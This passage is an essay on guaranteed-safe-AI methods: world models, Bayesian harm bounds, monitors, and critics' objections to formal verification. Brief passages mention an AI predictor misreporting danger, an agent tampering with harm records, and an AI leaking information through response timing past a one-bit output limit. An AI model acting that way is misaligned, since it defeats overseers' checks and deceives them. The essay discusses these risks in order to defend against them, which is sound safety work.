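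*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related theorem about rankings. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. Once the set of policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable except trivial ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the real environment does. But an exploitable model won't necessarily certify a dangerous policy. A model that overstates how fast people walk may wrongly rank a slow robot above a fast one, but it will not pass a robot that brakes too late. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to models that predict the most likely outcome than to those that over-approximate the possible outcomes.

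One response is to measure the world model's error during operation. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* estimates how far the model's predictions are from what the robot observes, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. With ordinary model errors, it had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a success rate similar to the others. Like any monitor, it helps only if it can detect the error while the robot still has a safe fallback.

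### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

A developer can also keep many candidate models instead of trusting one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, call these candidates theories. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to those data, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The results are called posterior weights.

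Suppose three theories about the shortcut remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm if the robot enters | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts never use it | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Forklifts use it rarely | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Forklifts use it constantly | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The weighted average is about 0.6%, but if the third theory is true, the robot has a 50% chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. Their first method picks the theory with the highest value in the last column, here the third, and uses its 50% probability of harm as the bound. They prove that this bound is eventually valid if the data points are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but a developer can't determine from the theorem how much data is enough.

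An agent that learns as it acts keeps changing its own data, so they prove another bound for that case. The system ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it, and takes the highest probability of harm among those it kept. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

this bound is valid at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

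For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true theory's prior weight was 0.01, α must be below 0.0005, and the system keeps all three theories about the shortcut. If the prior weight was one in a million, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The system then has to consider theories with almost no support, some of which may predict harm from almost any action. If the prior weight was zero, no positive α is small enough. No amount of data can give weight to a theory missing from the prior, so leaving it out is the Bayesian version of an over-constraint. The developer also has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior weight, because they don't know which theory is true.

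When the true theory is not among those considered and the data are independent, the weights settle on the theories closest to it, as measured by relative entropy. Rare events add little to that measure, so a theory can fit the data best and still be badly wrong about the one-in-a-million accident that a safety case is about.

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent began with equal weights on 1,024 possible explanations of the rewards, one of which was always true, so the hardest condition was met by design. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but earned little reward. With α close to 1, deaths were frequent. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as the simple weighted average. Even a guardrail that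 knew the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, because 25 actions in a row at 10% risk each kill the agent 93% of the time.

The data about harm can also be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If an agent interferes with the records, the second theory fits better. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so the system could treat tampering as a harm to avoid if the first theory counts it as one.

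In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different risk, that the predictor itself develops goals and misreports danger. They argue that their training method makes this unlikely, under stated assumptions. Their safety result is relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the real world, and they exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor with no data about forklifts could be honest about the shortcut and still be wrong.

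### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

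Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point with the Perseverance spacecraft. Engineers verified the software that helped land it on Mars, but their proof covered only faults in the code, not the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

Ammann quotes and answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the statement "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A model made of such statements doesn't need complete data about initial conditions, a requirement Dickson had considered a serious obstacle.

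The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology. Ammann answers that a proof doesn't need to simulate a human body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

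But the proposal also shows how easily an over-approximation can leave something out. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that listed only proteins would miss them. Herpes viruses use several of their own proteins together to enter a cell, so checking one pair at a time could miss this.

Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests a simpler arrangement in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it never makes anything else. The model would then need hardly any biology. As the critics say, the difficulty has moved, but the board that now faces it can refuse any sequence it doesn't understand. The board's list is also independent of the machine's proof.

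The equivalent for human psychology is harder to see. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and another commenter asks for one that covers how an AI might manipulate people. Ammann's post contains a partial answer. If a proof shows that a problem has only one correct solution, the AI can either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter points out that the AI could also send information through its response time, like the timing channels that seL4's proof leaves out. The approach is also limited because few useful requests have a single correct answer.

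Ammann accepts limits of this kind, recommending the approach for areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. That criticism is fair when an argument uses success in closed areas as evidence that the approach would work for advanced AI in general.

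Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks the condition. So Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The objection does apply to the word "guaranteed" if the people who rely on a certificate never see the condition.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives another argument that adequate world models are possible: an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world. But an attacker needs to understand only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier needs a model that covers every way things could go wrong. People might also be unable to understand the AI's model.

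### Do explicit assumptions help?

Ammann and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* both make the most general reply to the critics, which is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, relies on the assumption that the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the system.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows the advantage on a small scale. Its agent explores simple puzzle worlds, works out their rules, and writes them in Lean. It can then prove that a goal is reachable or impossible, even for sequences of actions it has never tried. If the world behaves differently from what a proof predicts, the researchers can trace the discrepancy to a particular rule. So far they have shown this only in worlds with discrete actions and immediate, visible results.

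All methods make assumptions, but not equally risky ones. When a robot is tested in the real warehouse, a wet floor will make it skid even if nobody thought of water, whereas a proof accounts for the wet floor only if someone put it in the model. Tests are much worse at finding rare events, but they don't depend in the same way on what the modeller thought to include.

Explicit assumptions can also be too numerous to check against each other for conflicts. At one minute per pair, checking 1,000 assumptions would take a reviewer about four years of full-time work, and checking 20,000, the number in some chip test environments, would take about 1,700 years. Reviewing assumptions one at a time is manageable, but small doubts about each one add up. If each of 1,000 assumptions independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%.

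AI reviewers could read far more pairs than people can. They would still need a reason to object, and assumptions can be too strong together when each seems sensible alone. Suppose a world model for the warehouse contains these three:

- The robot sounds an alarm for five seconds before it starts to move, and keeps sounding it until it stops.
- Everyone leaves the area within five seconds of hearing an alarm.
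- Nobody enters the area during an alarm.

A reviewer might accept all three. The first describes the robot's design, and the other two restate the site's safety rules. Together they imply that nobody is ever near a moving robot, so a robot without brakes would pass. No two of them imply this without the third, so even the four-year review would miss it. An engineer could find the problem in minutes by replacing the robot's controller with a random one, or by using the tool to search for a run in which a person is near the moving robot.

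With a level 1 simulator, even this review is impossible, because the assumptions are spread across the weights of a neural network. If the developer published every weight, a reader still couldn't tell whether the simulator has a rule about forklifts.
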